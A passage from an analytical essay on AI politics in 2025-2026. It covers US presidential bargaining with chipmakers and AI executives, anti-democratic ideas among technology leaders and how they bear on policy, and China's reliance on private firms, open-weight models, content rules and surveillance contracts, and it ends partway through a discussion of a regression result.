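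Congress had largely left the matter to the president. In December 2025 it left out of the annual defence bill a proposal, which Nvidia opposed, to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The scandal over Huang's affair changed that approach. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip measures to the next defence bill. One would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, so the president could no longer trade permission to sell them.

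### Stargate and the Gulf deals

On his first full day back in office, in January 2025, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with Altman, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. The money was private, so Congress did not have to approve it. Trump offered to speed up power supplies through emergency declarations, and he got credit for a project whose first site, in Texas, was already under construction.

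Executives have since offered investment figures to the president almost as gifts. At a White House dinner that September, Zuckerberg promised that Meta would spend at least $600 billion in the United States. A microphone then caught him telling Trump, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with."

In May 2025 Huang, Altman and Musk joined Trump in Saudi Arabia on the first stop of a Gulf tour. Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 of its best chips to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the Emirati president announced a planned data-centre campus, a huge site partly for OpenAI. The press reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. That same week the Commerce Department said it would withdraw Biden's framework limiting sales of advanced chips.

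In the Emirates, some of the people who govern also run the AI companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the company building the campus. He visited the White House in March 2025, and the Emirates promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, days before Trump took office, a firm Tahnoon backed had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and no public evidence shows that the purchase influenced the decision on chips. But the purchase was secret when the two governments announced the campus, so Congress could not ask about it.

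The Commerce Department used its ordinary licensing powers for the exports and did not approve them until November 2025, when it allowed G42 and Humain up to 35,000 top chips each, subject to security conditions. On the day of the approval, Huang watched Trump speak at a US-Saudi investment forum in Washington, a scene Orton depicts.

Allied leaders negotiate with Huang too. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, met him during an Asia-Pacific summit in October 2025, when Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the country. The government wanted about 50,000 of them and would pay for them from budgets that the National Assembly approves. According to Orton, Huang appeared in Berlin a year later to announce a partnership with the German government and companies on computing capacity for industry. Nvidia needs far less from Seoul or Berlin than from Washington, so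 these leaders bargained more like large customers than like officials granting a favour.

### Elon Musk's job in government

Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. Trump then gave him a leading role in the Department of Government Efficiency, an office created by executive order to cut federal spending and staff. Musk was a "special government employee", a category for temporary work of up to 130 days a year, and the Senate did not vote on his appointment. The White House told a court that he was an adviser with no authority to make decisions, but Trump told Congress that Musk headed the department. In March 2025 a federal judge found that Musk had probably exercised powers that require Senate confirmation, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

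For four months Musk had influence over agencies that regulated his companies or bought from them. He had less success using it against his AI competitors. He said publicly that Stargate did not have the money it promised, but Trump brushed this aside. The Wall Street Journal reported that he also tried to get xAI included in the Abu Dhabi campus and that the White House went ahead without it. He left the government at the end of May, and within a week Trump was threatening to cancel his companies' government contracts. Trump did not follow through, probably in part because the military and NASA depend on SpaceX. xAI still got its Pentagon contract that July.

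### Huang's reinstatement and the talk of a pardon

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November 2026, six days after its chairman had ruled it out. Trump had called for the reinstatement in public, and Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a report that Trump also telephoned into a board meeting to argue for Huang. It also quotes a White House spokesman who said the president was "totally involved". Nvidia acknowledged in its announcement that the board had relied on the government's assurances about security. Huang has since told senators that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President Vance offered to make officials available to the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

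The day after the reinstatement, Trump told the New York Post that a pardon for Huang was "always an option", though he did not think Huang would need one. Business Standard's *Pardon for reinstated Nvidia chief Huang was 'always an option', says Trump* (2026) also reports that he advised Huang to "tell the truth" to Congress.

Nobody has charged Huang with a crime, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has repeated that the Justice Department does not suspect him of one (Gooding, *Trump Floats Jensen Huang Pardon as DOJ Insists There's No Investigation*). However, the department was criminally investigating possible export violations involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. The woman Huang had the affair with had been an executive there. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denies giving her confidential information and says he did not believe Megaspeed was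 diverting chips to China.

A president can pardon someone before they are charged, so Trump's remark could affect how people cooperate with an investigation that is still open. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), the policy writer Karen Kornbluh treats the remark as a promise of impunity. That reads too much into an answer in which Trump played down the need for a pardon, but investigators would surely have preferred him to rule one out. Kornbluh also accuses the Commerce Department of failing to act on the Megaspeed case for a year.

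Congress has been much more active here than it was over the Gulf deals. House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

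### How personal bargaining does harm

A company can check whether it meets the conditions of a published rule. When the president decides case by case, the company has to find out what he wants, so access to him becomes valuable. Suppose a licence would earn a chipmaker $2 billion a year in profit and the company has a 50% chance of getting it. A friendly meeting that raises the chance to 60% is worth $200 million a year in expected profit, and a critical speech that lowers it to 40% costs the same amount. The company has good reason to seek the meeting and cancel the speech, even if nobody has threatened it.

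Some of the behaviour this predicts is easy to see. Altman, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, although companies give to presidents of both parties. Silence is harder to document, because nobody records the objections executives decide not to make. Anthropic's public refusal shows that a company can still speak out, but its competitors also saw how the refusal hurt it. Small companies may never even get a meeting.

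Policy made this way can also change quickly. Within five months in 2025, Nvidia's H20 chip was banned, then permitted again, then permitted for a fee. Companies and allied governments cannot plan data centres around rules that change so often. Foreign governments can also use the uncertainty. Fortune (2025) observed that the 15% deal made export controls "something like a bargaining chip". If Washington will relax a security rule in return for money from Nvidia, Chinese negotiators can reasonably ask what they could offer for the same concession.

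### The case for direct deals

Direct deals can be quick, which matters because AI changes within months and a formal rule may take a year to write. They also have a long history in strategic industries. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt recruited William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, to help run arms production, and many executives later worked in wartime Washington for a dollar a year. In 1962 John F. Kennedy pressed U.S. Steel into reversing a price rise. In 2023 Joe Biden negotiated voluntary safety commitments with seven AI companies.

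A president may also have good economic reasons to care about one executive. According to officials cited by CBS News, Trump pushed for Huang's return because of economic concerns. The jump in Nvidia's shares suggests that investors shared those concerns.

The argument that direct deals are faster is weaker than it appears. Trump announced the Gulf and H200 deals quickly, but Humain and G42 waited six months for their licences, and hardly any H200s had reached China seven months after he approved the sales. The historical cases also had safeguards that recent deals lack. A Senate committee under Harry Truman scrutinised the dollar-a-year men during the war, and Biden published the commitments he obtained from AI companies, which were the same for every company that signed.

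Presidents may legally announce private investments, call company directors and issue pardons. The legality of the payments on chip sales is much more doubtful. Even a lawful deal can weaken democratic control if Congress learns the terms too late to change them.

### Who has captured whom?

Critics of these deals often conflate two complaints. Some fear that executives have captured the state and are using public power for private profit, while others fear that supposedly private companies now do what the president wants. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would help with the first problem, but they would do little for a company that the government is threatening, which needs courts that will protect it.

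| Case | What the company or executive gained | What Trump or the government gained | Which worry it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales | Access to the Chinese market | A 25% duty | Mostly executives capturing the state |
| Stargate | Presidential backing | Credit for private investment | Neither strongly |
| Gulf deals | Very large customers | Investment pledges and diplomatic influence | Some of both |
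| Musk's job | Influence over agencies | Campaign money and spending cuts | Executives capturing the state, until the quarrel |
| Huang's reinstatement | His job | A say in who runs Nvidia | Mostly the state capturing executives |
| Anthropic's blacklisting | Nothing | Pressure on other suppliers | The state capturing executives |

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, takes the first view of Nvidia. She asked at the hearing why the government had let Huang risk national security for profit. The H200 decision partly supports her view, because Huang got much of what he had lobbied for. But he had to pay for it, and he now owes his position partly to the president, who sets the price.

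When Trump and a single executive fall out, the executive usually has more to lose. Musk was the largest donor of the 2024 election, but he could not stop Stargate, and he lost his influence after quarrelling with Trump. The companies are stronger as a group because the government needs their models and the stock market depends heavily on their success.

As with the Intel stake, competition with China over AI helps explain why the president gets involved, but not why he bargains personally. Biden faced the same competition but controlled chip sales mainly through published rules. Trump has also made similar deals that had nothing to do with AI competition, with drug companies over prices and with law firms he considered hostile. His successor could therefore stop making such deals and still compete with China.

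## Do anti-democratic ideas among technology leaders shape AI policy?

Several investors and executives with access to the White House have published doubts about democracy or praised writers who want to abolish it. They disagree with one another about whether voters should choose the government, though critics often treat them as one movement. Of their ideas, opposition to regulation and support for military AI have had the clearest effect on American AI policy, and neither requires a country to give up elections.

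### A state run like a company

Curtis Yarvin, an American software engineer, began blogging in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. He proposed replacing democracy with what he called neocameralism, in which a state is a business that owns a country. Investors hold tradable shares with one vote each and elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers who can leave but cannot vote unless they buy shares. Yarvin expects the state to treat them well because a badly run country would make less money.

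In *The state is not a stable eleemosynary institution* (Unqualified Reservations, 2007), Yarvin argues that a company is easier to keep honest than a democracy. A company owes every shareholder the same dividend, so if it pays some investors $10 a share and others $4, the fraud is visible in its accounts. A democracy, he says, is supposed to benefit all its citizens, but nobody can add up those benefits, so an organised group can take more than its share without anyone being able to prove it. He concludes that modern democracies are criminal institutions, though not murderous ones like Nazi Germany.

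Shareholders can stop managers from cheating them because courts and police enforce the contract, as Yarvin's own post acknowledges, but nobody could enforce it against a company that owns a country. Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch* objects that real chief executives are not sovereign and work under tighter constraints than Yarvin suggests. Yarvin's solution to the enforcement problem, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* quotes, was to make government weapons work only with authorisation codes, so that a disloyal unit could not use its guns. That would remove one of the few restraints on an autocrat, the need to keep the army's goodwill, and autonomous weapons could remove it more completely.

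The British philosopher Nick Land developed Yarvin's ideas in *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012). He borrows an argument from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe that a king has reason to preserve his country's wealth because he owns it, while an elected politician has reason to spend it before an opponent takes over. For committed "neo-reactionaries", Land writes, democracy "is not merely doomed, it is doom itself". He sums up the alternative as "No voice, free exit." Many dictators have looted their countries, which is evidence against the theory, and Yarvin himself thought that insecure dictators do this.

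Yarvin and Land both reject democracy outright, but neither takes Communist China as the model. In a passage Land quotes, Yarvin gives Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai as modern examples.

### Leaving instead of voting

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir and was an early investor in Facebook, wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (Cato Unbound, 2009) that "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He used "freedom" largely to mean free markets, which he thought most voters disliked. He argued that women's suffrage and the growth of welfare had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. He wanted to escape politics through the internet, space travel and floating settlements at sea, rather than take over the government. After an angry response, he added that no class of people should lose the vote, but that he had "little hope that voting will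 make things better."

The essay mentions neither AI nor China, but Thiel has since discussed both. In a 2018 debate he said that "crypto is libertarian, AI is communist", because AI helps a central authority watch and manage people. The next year he argued in The New York Times that AI was a military technology, and attacked Google for opening a laboratory in Beijing while withdrawing from Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. By then he had also given up on escaping politics. Chait (2016), in *Peter Thiel and the Authoritarian-Libertarian Alliance for Trump*, describes Thiel's speech at the Republican convention and his donation of more than a million dollars to help elect Trump.

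Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out a more detailed plan for escape in his 2022 book *The Network State*. People with shared values form an online community, jointly buy pieces of land around the world, and eventually persuade an existing government to recognise them as a state. The full definition, quoted in Kling's *Balaji-land*, includes a "recognized founder" and a "consensual government limited by a social smart contract", meaning rules written in software. Members consent by joining, and the definition does not require elections. The plan therefore bypasses democracy without asking existing countries to abolish it. a16z's *Ben Horowitz and Balaji Srinivasan on Netscape and Network States* treats China as a useful precedent, comparing online communities to Shenzhen, where Beijing tried out market rules before extending them.

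*Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit* (Smith and Burrows, 2021) treats floating settlements and Urbit, a computing project that Yarvin founded, as expressions of the same wish to break up nation states. It accepts that Urbit may never succeed. These projects do not need an AI policy, except perhaps one of government non-interference.

### Fewer rules or more weapons

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Fortune (2023) called it a defence of "infinite growth and libertarian capitalism". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* summarises its best-known passage as saying that impeding AI in any way is murder. Andreessen's wording is slightly narrower, since he applies "a form of murder" to deaths that AI could have prevented if people had not stopped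 its development. But he still treats almost any delay as lethal and ignores deaths that AI might cause.

Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists Nick Land among its "patron saints", which is Andreessen's most direct connection to an opponent of democracy. The manifesto also says that technologically strong liberal democracies protect peace and that weak ones lose to autocratic rivals. It rejects regulation, central planning and much of the expert establishment, but it does not reject elections.

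Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska want the government to do more. Their 2025 book *The Technological Republic* argues that talented engineers have spent their careers on shopping and social media and worked too little on national defence. They want Silicon Valley to work with the state as scientists did during the Second World War, and to build AI weapons before America's enemies do. Their ideal is a stronger democratic state with a shared national purpose, which would also be a valuable customer for Palantir.

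### What technology founders believe

Seven prominent authors are a poor sample of the technology industry. The best survey of ordinary founders is in Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra's *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives from a database of technology companies, and 691 (16%) replied. Most US respondents were millionaires, and they had supported Hillary Clinton over Trump by 75.2% to 8.8%.

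Few of the technology leaders surveyed were libertarians. When asked if they would like to live in a society where the government provided nothing but defence and police, 23.5% said yes, compared with 43.8% of Democrats and 62.5% of Republicans in the general public. Large majorities wanted higher taxes on the rich, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it raised taxes. But 82% also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74% wanted unions to have less influence.

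The researchers then tested whether founders disliked regulation simply because it would cost them money. They asked some respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% defended Uber and 96% defended the florists, even though they had no financial stake in the flower business. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the general public thought the florists were unfair. Founders were also more opposed than Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies. Computer science students at Stanford, who did not yet have companies to protect, held similar views.

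The survey is good evidence that many founders sincerely dislike regulation. It is much weaker evidence about their views on democracy, because none of the policy questions covered elections or courts. The founders scored low on authoritarianism, but the researchers measured that by asking which qualities people value in children, such as obedience or self-reliance. Someone could want self-reliant children and still want a chief executive to run the country. The survey also predates the AI boom, and a typical respondent ran a company of about 100 employees, too small to give its founder access to the president.

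Donations are a rougher but more recent measure of the industry's politics, and they show that some very rich and powerful people moved right while the industry as a whole did not. In 2024 Elon Musk, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz backed Trump, but more than 100 venture capitalists pledged to vote for Kamala Harris, and employees of the largest technology companies gave mostly to Democrats.

### From the texts to the White House

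The strongest evidence that Yarvin has influenced anyone in high office concerns Vice President JD Vance. In a 2021 podcast, Vance mentioned Yarvin while arguing that Trump should replace mid-level civil servants with his own supporters. Thiel had employed Vance at an investment firm and gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign. Vance's main speech on AI, in Paris in February 2025, showed no obvious influence from Yarvin. In it, Vance made a conventional case against heavy regulation and warned countries against relying on authoritarian regimes for technology.

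The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* repeats an unnamed senior adviser's claim to The Washington Post that everyone in a policymaking role had read Yarvin, but warns against overstating his role. It also says that Thiel gave seed money to one of Yarvin's companies. Yarvin told The New York Times in January 2025 that people "definitely" overstate his friendship with Vance, and that his ideas spread mostly through staff who read the same things online. Nobody outside the administration can easily check that, and staff who read Yarvin do not necessarily follow his advice.

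In *Is Curtis Yarvin influential*, the journalist Max Read suspects that writers often get the direction of influence backwards. On his account, Thiel already wanted power, and Yarvin supplied an intellectual justification for it. Read asks whether Musk's cuts to the federal workforce came from Yarvin's 2012 slogan "Retire All Government Employees" or from decades of ordinary conservative complaints about bureaucracy, which are enough to explain the cuts.

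Yarvin's early writings do not support Trump's way of governing. Astral Codex Ten points out that his proposed system required a ruler who had never sought election, a board that could remove him, and many small states competing for residents. Trump's government has none of these. At the time, Yarvin regarded right-wing populism as the route to Hitler. He now urges Trump to take more power, and Sellers reports in *In a New Post, Curtis Yarvin Thinks Trump Has Failed* that Yarvin considers the second term a lost opportunity.

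Thiel is connected to AI policy mainly through former colleagues. Michael Kratsios, his former chief of staff, directs the White House science office, and David Sacks, who worked with him at PayPal and wrote a book with him in the 1990s, was Trump's AI adviser. Both signed the AI Action Plan of July 2025. This shows that Thiel's associates had power, but not that they share his 2009 view of voting. Thiel has also given a different reason for opposing strict AI regulation. The Washington Post reported that in private lectures in 2025, he warned that fear of AI and other catastrophes could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government.

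Andreessen's influence is much easier to document. He said he spent about half his time at Trump's Florida club in the weeks after the 2024 election, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen's firm to become a White House AI adviser. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation. But money has not always been enough to keep regulation light. The Senate had already refused to block state AI laws, and Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

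People with ties to Palantir have also taken government positions. Jacob Helberg, formerly an adviser to Karp, became a senior State Department official for economic affairs. In June 2025 the Army made Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, a part-time lieutenant colonel, along with executives from Meta and OpenAI. The Pentagon's demand for faster military use of AI matches what Karp and Zamiska recommend, although Pentagon officials had wanted this since Project Maven began in 2017.

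| Author | Position on democracy | Best link to AI policy | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarvin | Rejects it | Some officials read him | Resemblance only |
| Land | Rejects it | Andreessen's praise | Resemblance only |
| Thiel | Doubts it, but would keep the vote | Kratsios, Sacks and Vance | Shared personnel |
| Srinivasan | Bypasses it | Former firm's links to the White House | Resemblance only |
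| Andreessen | Accepts it, rejects regulation | Lobbying, election spending and Krishnan | Direct statement and shared personnel |
| Karp and Zamiska | Want a stronger democratic state | Military contracts, Helberg and Sankar | Direct statement and shared personnel |

The grades concern AI policy alone. On the civil service, Vance's remark would count as a direct statement of Yarvin's influence.

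### Profit, China or ideology?

Commercial interest explains much of this without any appeal to political theory. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which would have to pay for lawyers and safety tests under stricter rules. The Wikipedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times report that Joe Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires helped move Andreessen towards Trump. The florist experiment suggests that principle also matters, but the principle is a belief in markets, which many supporters of democracy share.

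Chip exports are a useful test because a chipmaker's profits favor selling to China, while fear of China favors restricting sales. Jensen Huang lobbied to sell Nvidia's chips to China, while Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, wanted tighter controls. Each man took the position that suited his business, though both also cited the national interest. A belief that companies should run countries does not predict either position.

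Some of the Trump administration's policies contradict these writers' ideas. The government has bought shares in about 40 companies and ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model, which a libertarian would oppose. Yarvin did propose merging business and state, but he wanted investors to own the government, whereas under Trump the government owns part of the companies.

The evidence of anti-democratic influence would be stronger if officials avoided Congress or the courts when they could have got the same result by going through them. The Intel deal comes close, but Trump's habit of bargaining personally is a simpler explanation than Yarvin's or Thiel's ideas.

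The anti-democratic ideas do not appear to come from rivalry with China. Yarvin, Land and Thiel set them out between 2007 and 2012, before the US government saw AI as a contest with China, and they complained about voters, taxes and the growth of government. Andreessen and Karp do cite the rivalry. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk the technology posed and concluded that American companies should build as fast as they can.

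Karp and Zamiska's version could weaken democracy, although they mean to defend it. They warn that America's adversaries will not stop for "theatrical debates" about whether to develop military technology. Some are theatrical, but a legislature that skips debate leaves the decision to the generals and their suppliers, including Palantir.

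## Is China becoming more like its rivals by relying on private firms and open models?

China's best AI comes from private companies, several of which let anyone download their models. The Chinese government relies on markets to develop AI more than most people would expect of an autocracy, and it has treated entrepreneurs better since 2022. But neither the entrepreneurs nor anyone else outside the Communist Party can stop it from reversing course.

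### Private companies and public money

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company with money from his hedge fund. Moonshot is a start-up whose investors include Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company with shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. These firms choose their own research projects, poach one another's staff and undercut one another's prices. State-owned companies also train models, but none leads the field.

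To help AI firms, the state set up a national fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025. The fund had invested in a first batch of projects by October 2026, according to a headline in Caixin's (财新网) *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). City governments give start-ups computing vouchers that pay part of the bill for renting chips in a data centre. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025. Police forces, ministries and state-owned companies buy AI products, and the central government sets targets, such as 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

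Private money matters more for the leading models. In February 2025 Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the national fund. In China, as in the United States, private firms therefore build AI and pay for most of it. China was already relying on private firms in 2017, when the government began carrying out its AI plan and chose Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to lead the work on self-driving cars, city management and medical imaging.

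### The crackdown and what followed

After regulators stopped Ant's share sale in November 2020, they spent almost two years disciplining technology companies. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power and removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it sold shares in New York. The government also banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects. Some of the complaints were reasonable, and American and European regulators were also pursuing large technology companies at the time. But the tutoring ban destroyed most of a large industry, and the companies had no realistic way to challenge it.

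The campaign began to ease in April 2022, when the party's leaders promised to support internet companies because the economy was weak. That was seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI rivalry did not cause the change, though it later gave the government another reason to continue. On 17 February 2025, four weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Liang and Jack Ma, whose speech had preceded the crackdown. Xi told them this was a good time for private companies to show what they could do. Alibaba announced its spending plan a week later.

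A law to promote the private economy took effect that May. It promises private companies equal treatment and limits officials' power to impose arbitrary fines or raid businesses in other provinces for money. It also affirms the party's leadership and gives party organisations inside companies a role in political guidance. A company could plausibly use the law against a greedy county government, since party leaders also dislike local officials extracting money this way. The law would be much less useful against the leaders themselves, because they control the courts.

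### Why companies publish their models

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can no longer charge everyone who uses it. Chinese companies have less to lose from this than American ones. Many foreign customers would not send confidential data to a server in China but may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines. American export controls also leave Chinese companies short of advanced chips, but users of an open model supply their own. Liang argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy protects a lead only briefly when technology moves fast, and that publishing earns a company respect and helps it attract talent.

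By September 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were all open. Zhou (周, 2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that they cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American models, sometimes less than a tenth, and presents this as a challenge to the American business model. But Zhou notes that Meta, an American company, also released an open model that August.

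The government has its own reasons to allow this, since cheap models help it meet its adoption targets and foreign developers who build on Chinese technology make China harder to isolate. TMTPost's (钛媒体) *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* quotes a spokesman for the state planning agency, who praised DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models in July 2026 and said people had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese developers also argue for open models on security grounds, saying that defenders can inspect and adapt them to protect their own systems.

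The Communist Party loses little control at home when Chinese firms release open models, because its content rules apply to anyone who offers an AI service to the Chinese public. Developers abroad can download a model and train the censorship out of it, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, but people using public chatbots in China still get a filtered version. A skilled programmer in China could run Perplexity's version privately but could not legally offer it as a public chatbot.

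### Why some models are closing

In the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry held about a month of talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) adds that the meetings also covered harsher penalties for stealing AI technology. Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) reports that the controls under consideration extended to training data and chip designs.

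In *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) observes that such limits would mirror recent moves in Washington. They would closely resemble the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the Chinese talks seem to have begun at about the same time as that order, or slightly earlier, so Beijing was probably not just copying it. The Straits Times links the Chinese effort to concern about American models such as Mythos, which suggests that a shared fear led both governments toward similar limits.

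That July, Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech he demanded that AI remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore thinks Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November and chose to keep the weights closed. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that developers can reach it only through Alibaba's own services. The decision mostly fits Alibaba's past practice. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, notes that Alibaba had published the weights of a Max model only once before, in August 2026, and still plans to open smaller Qwen4 models.

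No public evidence shows that officials ordered Alibaba to close its model. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max priced in dollars, whereas the ministry had been discussing how to keep foreigners away from such models. Profit is a simpler explanation, since a cloud company earns more when its customers cannot run the model on a competitor's servers. If profit was the motive, Alibaba has become more like OpenAI and Anthropic by closing its model, but this has little to do with how China is governed.

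### Party cells, golden shares and content rules

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any company with three or more party members. In many firms the organisation does little beyond holding meetings, but it gives the party a channel to managers that no Western government has. The state has also bought golden shares. In 2021 a fund backed by the internet regulator took 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, along with a seat on its board. Another such fund took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. Unlike the American golden share in U.S. Steel, the Chinese ones mainly help officials supervise what the public reads and watches.

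Chinese officials can restrict people as well as companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had advised leading AI executives and researchers not to visit the United States, for fear that the travelers would reveal secrets or be detained by American officials. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. American AI companies also limit what their staff may disclose, but their engineers can normally fly to Beijing, resign or join a foreign competitor without government permission.

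Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services. The rules forbid content that could undermine the political system and require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a February 2024 technical standard for applying these rules, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer, some of which also concern politics. The second limit stops a company from passing by having its model refuse to discuss China.

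Tests show that the rules affect what the models write. In a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models were also more evasive in English, so a shortage of uncensored Chinese training text cannot fully explain the difference. American government evaluators found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. The evaluators work for China's rival, but their result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

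The Trump administration's ideological-neutrality rule covers only government purchases, so a company can avoid it by not selling to the government, whereas the Chinese rules cover every chatbot available to the public.

### How China made AI a security matter

Chinese leaders, like American ones, have presented AI as a matter of national security. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that the central government used this framing to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He traces it to old anxieties about technological weakness and to the party's concern for its own survival, and says great-power tension adds to both. He also warns that the framing could backfire by making the AI industry inward-looking and nationalistic.

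Although China is an autocracy, Beijing has to persuade provinces and cities to carry out its plans, because it depends on them and they have interests of their own. Scholars call this "fragmented authoritarianism". *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) describes how Beijing used its 2017 AI plan to direct local governments to build AI industries and parks, and how they pursued economic growth at the expense of Beijing's security aims. China wanted to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025 but had reached only about 30% by 2024. In July 2025 Xi publicly criticised local officials for reckless investment in strategic industries.

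Bartley argues that China's system has become a hybrid. Local governments and markets still have room to act where growth is the main aim, but since 2022 the party has taken direct control of technologies it considers vital, including advanced chips and AI, and has pressed private firms to follow its priorities. He attributes much of this change to American export bans, which created a gap that local subsidies could not fill.

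Bartley's general argument is persuasive, but the timing doesn't fit it well. The two government documents he cites as evidence of tighter coordination date from July 2021 and the summer of 2022, before the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. Earlier American restrictions on companies such as Huawei could still have contributed. If Bartley is right that rivalry has made China's chip industry more centralised, this happened during the same years in which China treated its software companies more gently. American pressure would then be moving part of the Chinese economy away from the American model.

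### Surveillance contracts and private innovation

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether innovation and repression could support each other in China's facial-recognition industry. If they do, a government that wants inventive private companies may have less reason to loosen its political control. The paper matched news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts and the records of 7,837 companies. Police and other security bodies had 28,023 contracts with these companies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

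Police in China's prefectures, administrative areas usually built around a city, bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A booming economy might have caused both the protests and the purchases, so the researchers repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from the weather and from protests elsewhere. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

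The weather also helped the researchers to test whether the purchases work. A simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. With other factors left out, the main result is:

Unrest = 0.92 × Conditions − 0.23 × (Conditions × AI)

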